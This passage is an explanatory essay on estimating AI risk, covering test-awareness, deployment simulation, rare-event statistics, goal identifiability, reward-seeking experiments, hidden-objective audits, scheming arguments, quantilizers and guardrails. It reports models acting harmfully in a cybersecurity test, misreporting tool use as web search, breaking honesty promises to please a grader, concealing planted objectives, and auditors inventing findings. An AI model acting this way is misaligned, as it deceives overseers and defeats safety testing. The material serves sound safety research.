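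Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules, a situation that came up in practice. When it then built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

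Those percentages come from tests in which an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside tests, but it thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the situation was fake in some way, so the experiment can't show how often the models would do the same thing if they believed the situation was real.

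Tests can make a model look better than it is, if it detects them and behaves well as a result, or worse, if it treats them as having no real consequences and behaves recklessly. An engineer who knows that her measurements may be 20% too high can add a margin for that, but a tester who doesn't know the size of the error, or even its direction, can't work out how large a margin to add. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build alignment tests that represent how a model will behave in use.

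### Replaying real conversations

If a model cannot tell tests from real use, it cannot treat them differently. Developers have therefore begun to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

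Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often its models would misbehave in various ways, then compared the predictions with what happened after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about 10 or more. The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation.

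When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

A developer can use a record of errors like this to set a margin. Suppose she will tolerate 35 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 answers. To allow for the median error, she needs a prediction below about 23 per 100,000. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, she needs a prediction below 1.7. This margin is a safety factor on a rate, and the record supports its size only for the kinds of behaviour and use it covers.

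The record doesn't cover very rare behaviour. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, that rate would produce five cases daily. Old conversations may also miss what people will do with a more capable model. The main study replayed one answer at a time, whereas the Mythos 5 incident unfolded over nearly 1,900 actions. OpenAI has made some progress with agents by having another model imitate the tools they use. When that model had enough background information, an automated judge could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones.

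### Behaviour too rare to observe

With enough users, even very rare behaviour will appear. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in use (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). Several groups are therefore trying to estimate the rates of such events before they occur.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a technique called importance sampling, in which a second, deliberately unsafe model helps estimate the chance that the model under test gives a harmful answer to a particular question. Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the model under test is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The tested model's rate is then 1/10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in a million, and the tester can estimate it from a few hundred of the unsafe model's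 answers instead of several million from the model under test. This works only if the unsafe model produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the model under test.

The rate for one question is weak evidence of the rate across all the questions people ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that searches for the prompts that cause severe behaviour and estimates how likely they are. It tests the method on extreme consumption of computing resources in ten open models and two leading commercial ones. The estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts, so a tester who assumes the wrong distribution can get a precise estimate that doesn't apply to the prompts people actually send.

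Another approach is to extrapolate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that measures how readily each prompt in a small set produces a bad behaviour, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the worst cases among far more prompts. This raises the same problem the engineer has with the tails of her distributions. The forecast is sound if the worst prompts continue the pattern of the milder ones. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular password, or only when it is sure its actions are real, may show no such pattern.

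Real use is the only sample certain to come from the right situations, and it grows quickly. After three days without a failure at a million uses a day, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. Monitoring real use is a sensible way to learn about wrong doses or rude answers, if somebody notices the failures and people can tolerate a few of them, but it is a poor way to learn about catastrophes. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, someone who knows only that a model has run for a year without causing a catastrophe should give it an even chance of running for another year without causing one.

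## Can a trained model's goals be worked out from its behaviour or its internals?

A model can hide a harmful goal by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Even if a developer could watch everything the model does, in tests and in use, she might not be able to tell what its goal is, because different goals can produce the same behaviour.

This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether even an unlimited amount of the same kind of evidence could single out one hypothesis from its rivals. Enough breaking tests would establish the average strength of the mill's rods, but no number of tests on smooth rods would show whether the engineer's formula holds for notched ones.

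### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation. The planner turns those scores into behaviour π, with whatever mistakes and biases the person has. The observer sees only π and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

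The same description applies to an AI model. Suppose a model can either report or hide the mistakes it finds in its own work, and it always reports them. At least three pairs are consistent with this behaviour.

| Score for reporting | Score for hiding | How the model chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher score | Reports |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the lower score | Reports |
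| 0 | 0 | Reports, whatever the scores are | Reports |

The model in the second row has the goal of hiding its mistakes but always takes the worst action for achieving it. The model in the third row has no goal. More observations would not help the developer choose between the rows, because all three models report their mistakes every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it is only the planner that ignores the reward.

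Scientists with too many hypotheses usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function pair, and find that it doesn't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite. Getting from the first row to the second takes only one minus sign on the reward function and another on the planner, so the program hardly gets longer. They also conjecture that the pair most people would call correct is longer than any of these, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

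Nobody believes the second row, since a model that writes working software is clearly not perfectly bad at achieving its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, since they point out that people judge one another's wishes all the time and often reach the same verdict. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and how people go wrong, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. So the theorem allows goals to be inferred from behaviour, but only with an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour.

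Assuming that the model is competent rules out the second row but leaves a more realistic doubt. Suppose a model finds 70 of the 100 bugs that a tester has hidden in some programs. The other 30 may be beyond its ability, or it may be leaving them in place on purpose. The tester could rule out the second explanation by assuming that the model always does its best, but that is an assumption about its goals.

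### What stays open when the model is competent

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If we double every score, or add 10 to each, the model makes the same choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which other differences between reward functions cannot be detected from various kinds of data.

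One such difference is when the rewards arrive. A delivery robot might get 10 points for each parcel it delivers. Another might get 5 for picking the parcel up and 5 for delivering it, and lose 5 if it gives up on the way. If a point is worth the same whenever it comes, both robots earn 10 for every delivery and nothing for an abandoned parcel, so they behave alike. They would also behave alike in another city, because the extra points cancel out on any route.

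A developer can safely overlook other differences in goals only while the models' surroundings stay the same. Suppose two models can each take a sure gain worth 4 or a gamble that succeeds half the time. The first model values success at 10 and failure at 0. The second likes gambling for its own sake and values both outcomes at 5. The gamble is worth an average of 5 to both models, so both always gamble, and the developer can't tell them apart by their choices at these odds. If the chance of success falls to 1 in 5, the gamble is worth only 2 to the first model, which takes the sure gain. It is still worth 5 to the second, which keeps gambling.

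### What behaviour can rule out in a new environment

An observer can sometimes use a model's past behaviour to rule out a choice in advance. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived exact conditions for this under strong assumptions. They assume that the model always takes the action it expects to turn out best, given its picture of how the world works, and that this picture is right about the effects of its actions in the training environment. They also assume that the observer has seen every action tried there and can measure the outcome the model is aiming for.

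The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure, and for them B always worked and A worked half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. It seems natural to predict that the AI will prescribe B.

Nobody can be sure. The other 60% of patients never had that blood pressure in training, so the AI could believe anything about how the treatments would work on them at that blood pressure. Patients like the 40% contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, to B's advantage. Those like the other 60% could shift that by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI could see B's advantage as anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

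Now suppose that 80% of the training patients had that blood pressure, with the same results. Their results would favour B by 0.4, and those of the remaining 20% could favour A by at most 0.2, so the observer could rule out A. With these success rates, she can rule it out whenever more than two-thirds of the patients have that blood pressure. This is an additive margin like the engineer's, because the quantity she measured exceeds the largest error she could be making.

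The result depends on knowing what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever she saw the AI do in training. Each additional environment in which she has seen the AI act correctly narrows the range of decisions it might make.

The assumption about the goal matters more here. Suppose the AI is really pursuing a stand-in for recovery, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of the patients who recover also count as successes by the AI's measure. In the original example, the range of possible values for B's advantage then widens from −0.4 to 0.8 out to −0.64 to 0.82. If she knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to recovery, the advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1, which rules nothing out. Bellot and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour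 could still be bounded when a model has learned a slightly wrong goal. In principle it could, but the observer can't infer the 90% figure from the AI's behaviour, so she has to assume it or find it out in some other way.

### Giving a model conflicting beliefs about its grader

One way to tell which of two goals a model has is to put it in a situation where they would lead to different actions. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, have an automated grader score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

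Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished reward-seeking from caring about what developers want by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model that cares about what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader's. They used training documents because a capable model might treat an instruction in the prompt as a test and act on what it thought the tester wanted.

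The models were saved versions, or checkpoints, from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

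A developer who had seen the late checkpoint only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and might reasonably have called it honest. The experiment created a situation in which her rival hypotheses predicted different behaviour, much as a change in the odds distinguishes the two gamblers.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a trait that can vary with context. A model may think about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training, but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't separate a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal, because the two behave alike while a grader is present. In some of their examples, models recognised that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, inferred this from a contrast between grader and user, and wrote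 its code the way the user preferred.

The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A small project on a different model doesn't refute the finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, or not to a degree that this method detects.

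The method also has a limit that more runs would not remove, which is another case of completeness uncertainty. Højmark and colleagues could distinguish these two goals because they had thought of both. If a model were pursuing a third goal that nobody had listed, the documents would not have revealed it.

### Searching for a planted goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only behaviour, but a developer can also look inside her model. The three models that report their mistakes would presumably decide to do so through different internal steps. To infer their goals from those steps, however, the developer would have to know which pattern of internal activity amounts to wanting something. The available tools are also still unreliable, as shown by attempts to detect when a model believed a prompt was a test.

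Researchers can measure how well such searches work by planting a goal and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it not to admit to this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

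Three successes out of four is a weak basis for estimating a success rate, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The difference in the teams' access is more informative. A team with the training data could search it for the documents that had taught the model about the graders' quirks, but there may be no such documents for a goal that nobody planted.

Developers now use AI models to audit new models, because people can't interview each one at length. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that the auditing systems developers rely on largely failed in AuditBench, a recent benchmark, when the target models had been hardened against discovery. To improve on this, Rosu and Wang trained an auditor on targets with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. Their auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5,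 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behaviours came from training. These scores don't give the chance of finding a hidden goal.

Early attempts to train the auditor rewarded it for alarming findings, or simply for naming the planted behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming results or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, and the targets had to include some with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

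These experiments differ from the real problem in several ways. In the original exercise, the teams knew there was something to find, and somebody who knew the right answer could mark their work. The planted goal was also simple enough to write down in a sentence. A goal that nobody planted might be vaguer, or might be a mixture of tendencies that can't be described in one sentence.

The difference affects how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a harmful goal. The developer in the earlier example thought there was a 5% chance that her model had one. If audits find 75% of such goals and never raise false alarms, a clean audit lowers the chance to 1.3%. If they find 75% of planted goals but only 10% of unplanted ones, it lowers the chance to 4.5%. She can't measure the detection rate for unplanted goals directly, because she would need a collection of models already known to have harmful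 goals that nobody planted.

### Where a starting probability could come from

The developer's 5% was invented, and a real figure is hard to get. Knight would have asked for a record of many powerful models with known goals, and no such record exists.

One proposal is to count the goals that would lead a model to behave well in training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered models that do so in order to gain power later. Many goals would give a model a reason to do this, since power is useful for almost any goal, whereas relatively few would make it behave well for the reasons its developers had in mind. If training simply arrives at some goal that leads to high scores, that goal is more likely to come from the larger group. Carlsmith thought the size of the group deserves some weight unless we know why training would avoid it, though he did not claim that all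 such goals are equally likely. He put the chance of this kind of scheming at about 25%, given models that are capable enough and trained by ordinary methods.

Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no in 20 cases, and has seen the right answers for 10 of them. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the other 10, and only one is entirely right. Anyone who counted these as equally likely would expect the network to do no better than chance on new cases. Real networks regularly do far better, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

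This is a good objection to counting alone. The result of a count also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Splitting them into "harmful" and "harmless" suggests a one-in-two chance of a harmful goal, and a finer list of harmful goals suggests a much higher chance. But Belrose and Pope's argument shows that the probability depends on what training favours, not that it is low. Networks generalise well on familiar kinds of task, but this is only indirect evidence about which goals they acquire.

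Some researchers have begun to measure directly which traits training favours. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models, and they hope such measurements will provide common ground in a debate that has so far relied on qualitative arguments.

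Biologists have a well-known formula for a similar problem. The Price equation splits the change in the average level of a trait, z, into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here w is how well each individual reproduces compared with the average. The first part is selection, which makes a trait more common if those who have it reproduce more. The second covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

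To apply this to a model, we can treat its answers as the individuals and their rewards as reproductive success. Suppose that 10% of the answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that these earn 0.6 points on average while the rest earn 0.5. If the number of answers of each kind grows in proportion to its reward, the share that involves such reasoning rises to 0.1 × 0.6/0.51, or 11.8%, after one round. Its odds grow by a fifth every round, so it would pass one-half after 13 rounds, or after 38 if it had started at 1 in 1,000. In this example, a low starting share only delays the outcome, as long as the advantage lasts. In real training, the advantage may shrink as the other answers improve.

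*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to a model's internal features, which are recurring patterns in its activity. The experimenters trained a model on school mathematics problems and followed three features. At the start, one correlated with high reward, one with low reward and one with neither. The equation accurately accounted for how such features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and course of the change could differ between features.

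*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works on one kind of problem is reinforced only when that kind comes up, whereas working out what the grader wants helps on every kind. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. For a similar reason, Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

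This work could eventually replace part of the guess with a measurement, but it can't yet supply a probability for the goals that worry people most. If a harmful goal never affects how a model behaves in training, it has no correlation with reward. The selection term is then zero, and training neither spreads the goal directly nor removes it. The goal may still spread by accident if it tends to accompany something that earns rewards, but researchers would have to recognise it well enough to measure how often it appears before they could predict this.

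### Disagreements about what trained models want

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lays out the book's argument as four claims: present techniques can produce an AI far more capable than people, its goals will not include human survival, it will be able to overpower us, and we will get no second try. The conclusion requires all four, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Part of the second claim is that people can neither specify nor inspect a trained system's goals.

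Critics think the evidence already constrains these goals. In an earlier essay, *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Belrose and Pope stressed that developers can read and change every number inside a network and choose every input it receives, which nobody can do with a person. Højmark and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports the idea that goals leave measurable traces, although its results were not reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that reading the numbers is different from understanding them, and that evidence from today's models may not apply to a system that could overpower its developers.

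The theorems of Bellot and colleagues help to clarify where the two sides disagree. A model's past behaviour can rule out some actions in a new situation if developers can say how that situation will differ from earlier ones and have seen the model in enough similar situations. If they can say only that it will differ, past behaviour rules out nothing. Critics tend to expect a series of small, recognisable changes from one model to the next, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one change that nobody can try out in advance. Neither expectation follows from the theorems, which also assume that the observer knows roughly what the model is trying to achieve.

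Others doubt that a model has definite goals to be uncertain about. Belrose and Pope also belong partly to this group, since their 2024 essay rejects the picture of a goal as a separate component that training fills in. In their view, talk of a model's goals is shorthand for patterns in its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues similarly say that a model has a "goal" or "belief" when it behaves as if it had one. A model that reasons about its grader in one kind of task but not in another fits this view better than the idea of a single fixed aim.

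If the doubters are right and a model has a loose collection of habits rather than a stable goal, it is less likely to carry out a long, coherent plan against its developers, so they have less reason to fear a catastrophe. But its behaviour may also be harder to predict, because evidence from one situation may not apply to another. The model might be honest about its code and dishonest about its expenses, so developers would have to check each separately and would find it just as hard to set a design margin.

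Barrett and colleagues propose modelling an AI trained with current techniques as a system whose complete set of learned goals nobody can inspect or list. They treat this as a modelling assumption and do not try to settle whether goals can be inspected. They describe it, using the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term, as a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is not strictly true but true enough for the purpose, like the frictionless surfaces of school physics. They argue that the interpretability tools such an inspection would need do not exist yet, and that behavioural tests would not be enough. They add that the assumption needs more theoretical work before anyone can rely on it with high confidence for future systems.

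For a developer who has to show that a system is safe, this is a cautious assumption, like an engineer's use of a low value for the strength of steel. It prevents her from counting good goals in her favour. Yudkowsky and Soares use it instead as a step towards the conclusion that a model's goals would be harmful. But goals that nobody can inspect aren't necessarily harmful, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need a reason to think that most of the goals training might produce are harmful, which returns to the dispute over counting.

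Barrett and colleagues also rank systems by how far people can check claims about them. Claims are easiest to check for systems that engineers can test directly, where the remaining uncertainty may be mostly aleatory. They are harder to check for systems that exist but are too complicated to test exhaustively, which seems a fair description of today's models. They are harder still to check for systems that nobody has built but that resemble earlier ones, and hardest for systems without precedent, such as the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As claims become harder to check, epistemic uncertainty increasingly dominates, until people can evaluate only the quality of the reasoning.

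A designer can sometimes make a system more testable. In one scenario, a fictional robot maker wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code but worries that the agent may be scheming. The company adds controls, including physical safeguards on the robots that are effective no matter how capable the agent is.

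## Can harm be bounded without knowing the goals?

Physical safeguards on a robot limit the harm it can do, whatever the goals of the agent controlling it. Several researchers have tried to build a similar limit into how an AI system chooses its actions. Such a limit might be unnecessary if a model whose goals were nearly right did almost no harm. An ordinary design margin relies on small errors having small effects, so that a little extra steel makes up for steel that is a little too weak.

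### When a small error does great harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a case where the proportion does not hold. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. Their example is an online content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only two of these into the objective. Whichever two they chose, the total value to the designers rose at first and later fell below its starting level.

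A simpler version with invented numbers shows how large the harm can get. Suppose users' dissatisfaction with the content starts at 4 and the damage to their well-being at 1/4, a total of 4.25. Each step of optimisation halves the dissatisfaction and doubles the damage, but the objective counts only the dissatisfaction. After two steps both are 1 and the total is 2. After four steps the total is back at 4.25, after ten it is about 256, and after twenty it is about 262,000. Nothing in the objective stops the optimisation, because each step still lowers dissatisfaction.

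The result is very different if the objective includes well-being but gives it the wrong weight.

| Weight given to well-being, as a share of its true weight | Total when the system stops |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.000 |
| 90% | 2.003 |
| 10% | 3.5 |
| 1% | 10.1 |
| 0% | grows without limit |

A wrong weight is a case of parameter uncertainty, and in this example even a tenfold error does limited harm. Leaving out well-being is a case of completeness uncertainty, and the harm has no limit. So the harm from an error in a goal depends on the kind of error as well as its size.

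Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives exact conditions for unlimited loss. The robot must optimise a fixed objective as far as possible, and that objective must ignore at least one attribute and always favour more of the attributes it includes. States of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for instance, if every attribute has diminishing returns and a few technical assumptions hold. (Formally, for any given level, the set of achievable states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. If the damage to well-being could never exceed 8, the total in the example would stop at about 8.1.

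Real training doesn't meet these conditions. Developers eventually stop training, and they revise the objective when they dislike the results. A trained model also may not pursue a single fixed objective, since its goals can't simply be inferred from its behaviour or its internals. These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but they show only that unlimited harm isn't guaranteed. A developer who wants a margin needs a reason to think the harm is small.

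Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out what would supply one. If the robot kept every omitted attribute constant, any gain on its objective would be a real gain, but it would have to protect a large and unknown set of things. Alternatively, the person could revise the objective at regular intervals. This helps if the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its objective requires, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and does not interfere with her revisions. She must also always include the attributes that currently matter most to her. Revision does not help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, so the only safe choice is to switch that robot off at once. In the example with well-being, someone who checked after every step would stop at the second, but she would not have that chance if the first step were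 a catastrophe.

### A safety factor for choosing actions

The harm in the theorem comes from optimising an objective as far as possible, so another remedy is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with others on limiting optimisation, including one by Jessica Taylor. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, is the closest thing to a safety factor for an AI system's choices.

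A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the things a careful employee might do, weighted by how likely she is to do each. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it ranks these actions by how well they score on its objective and picks at random from the best fraction, q. If q is 1, it imitates the source. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest score.

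Let p(a) be the probability that the source takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which may be zero but not negative. The quantilizer drops the low-scoring actions and scales up the rest, so it never takes an action with a probability above p(a)/q. Therefore

expected harm ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × the source's expected harm.

Suppose the only harm is a disaster that the source causes one time in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in 10,000. A maximiser would cause it every time if the disastrous action scored best.

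The inequality holds for every cost function that is never negative, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the harm is or what the objective has left out. MIRI reports that Taylor proved no other method with this guarantee does better on the objective. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions from its score has no such guarantee, because it too tends to settle on one action, which could be disastrous.

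A quantilizer can be up to 1/q times as likely to cause a disaster as its source, so the margin has to come from the source being safer than the developer's limit. A developer who will tolerate one disaster in 10,000 actions and wants a q of 0.01 needs a source 100 times safer than that, with at most one disaster in a million actions. By the rule of three, she would need to see about three million of the source's actions without a disaster to establish this by testing alone. If she trains a model to imitate the careful employee, and the imitation causes disasters ten times as often as the employee does, the bound is ten times higher.

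The guarantee also limits how far the quantilizer can surpass its source. Suppose a task requires a plan so good that the source would match it only once in a billion attempts. To produce such plans reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, which could make a disaster up to a billion times as likely as it is under the source. If the source causes a disaster once in a million attempts, the guarantee then provides no protection.

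Repeated decisions are another weakness. Suppose the quantilizer makes three decisions, each with a q of 0.01, and the disaster happens only if it makes one particular combination of choices. Each choice can be up to 100 times as likely as under the source, so the combination can be up to a million times as likely. If the source would produce it one time in a million, the bound on the disaster's probability rises to 1. But if the harms of the decisions simply add up, the total stays within 100 times the source's total. To know which case applies, the developer needs some knowledge of the harm she hoped to leave unspecified.

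The bound can also fail if the unmeasured effects of ordinary actions are sometimes good. Suppose half of an employee's actions each do 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other half each do 1,000 units of hidden good, so the average harm is zero. If the best-scoring hundredth contains only harmful actions, the quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm on average, although the bound, 100 times the employee's average, is still zero. According to *when to use quantilization*, if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation keeps a bound. The essay presents this as a better description of fully general, autonomous work than Taylor's assumption, but leaves open whether some narrower but important tasks would suit a quantilizer.

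A developer can get the same bound on a small scale by drawing 100 actions from the source and taking the best one. A disastrous action can't be chosen unless it is among the 100, so its probability rises at most a hundredfold. The method becomes impractical when q is very small. An advocate of building risk-averse AI systems, commenting on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

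### Judging an action by the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. It considers several theories of the world that fit the evidence equally well, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the guardrail averages the theories' forecasts of harm, the result may be too low because the wrong theories can outweigh the right one. If it uses the highest forecast instead, the true chance of harm can't be greater than that forecast.

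This is maximin reasoning, but Bengio and colleagues limit it to theories that are still plausible, so that an unsupported theory can't block every action. They measure plausibility by the posterior, which is a theory's probability after updating on the evidence with Bayes' theorem. Suppose an agent proposes an action and the guardrail has three candidate theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
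|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 0.7%. If the limit is 2%, a guardrail that used this average would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. If α is 0.05, it keeps theories A and B but drops C, so the worst remaining forecast is 1% and the action is allowed. If α is 0.004, it also keeps C, whose forecast of 50% exceeds the limit, so the action is rejected.

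By the theorem, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that the guardrail never drops the true theory must set α below 0.05 times that theory's prior probability. If the true theory had a prior probability of 10%, α must be below 0.005, so the guardrail has to keep C and reject the action. With 95% probability, the true chance of harm then stays at or below the worst forecast for every action the agent ever proposes. But the developer doesn't know which theory is true, so she has to guess its prior probability. If it was one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million, and the guardrail will keep a great many alarming theories.

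Bengio and colleagues tried this in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and any reward above a certain level ended the game in an explosion. The guardrail considered 1,024 possible ways of assigning the rewards, all equally likely at the start, so 95% assurance required an α below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, and values in between did about as well as using the average forecast. A guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of options that had a true 50% chance of exploding.

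The same trade-off would apply to a useful AI system, and Bengio and colleagues list it as an open problem. Another open problem is how to calculate the probabilities at all when the theories describe the real world. A neural network could estimate them, but its estimates would contain errors, and the agent might learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe.

A guardrail that learns from records of harm also has an identifiability problem. "This action causes harm" and "this action causes the system to record harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough α would probably keep both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before there is any evidence that tampering is possible.

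### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier built similar caution into the agent itself. Their agent considers many models of how the world might respond to its actions. If it is "95% pessimistic", it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches 95%, then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person.

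The agent is cautious because it considers models that the evidence has not ruled out. For any event that has never happened, such as the release of a certain poison, there is a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and gives no reward ever after. Past data fit this model as well as they fit the truth, so an agent that is pessimistic enough keeps considering it and expects no reward after causing the event. The designers don't need to describe the poison or anticipate it for this to work.

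Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent causing such an event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

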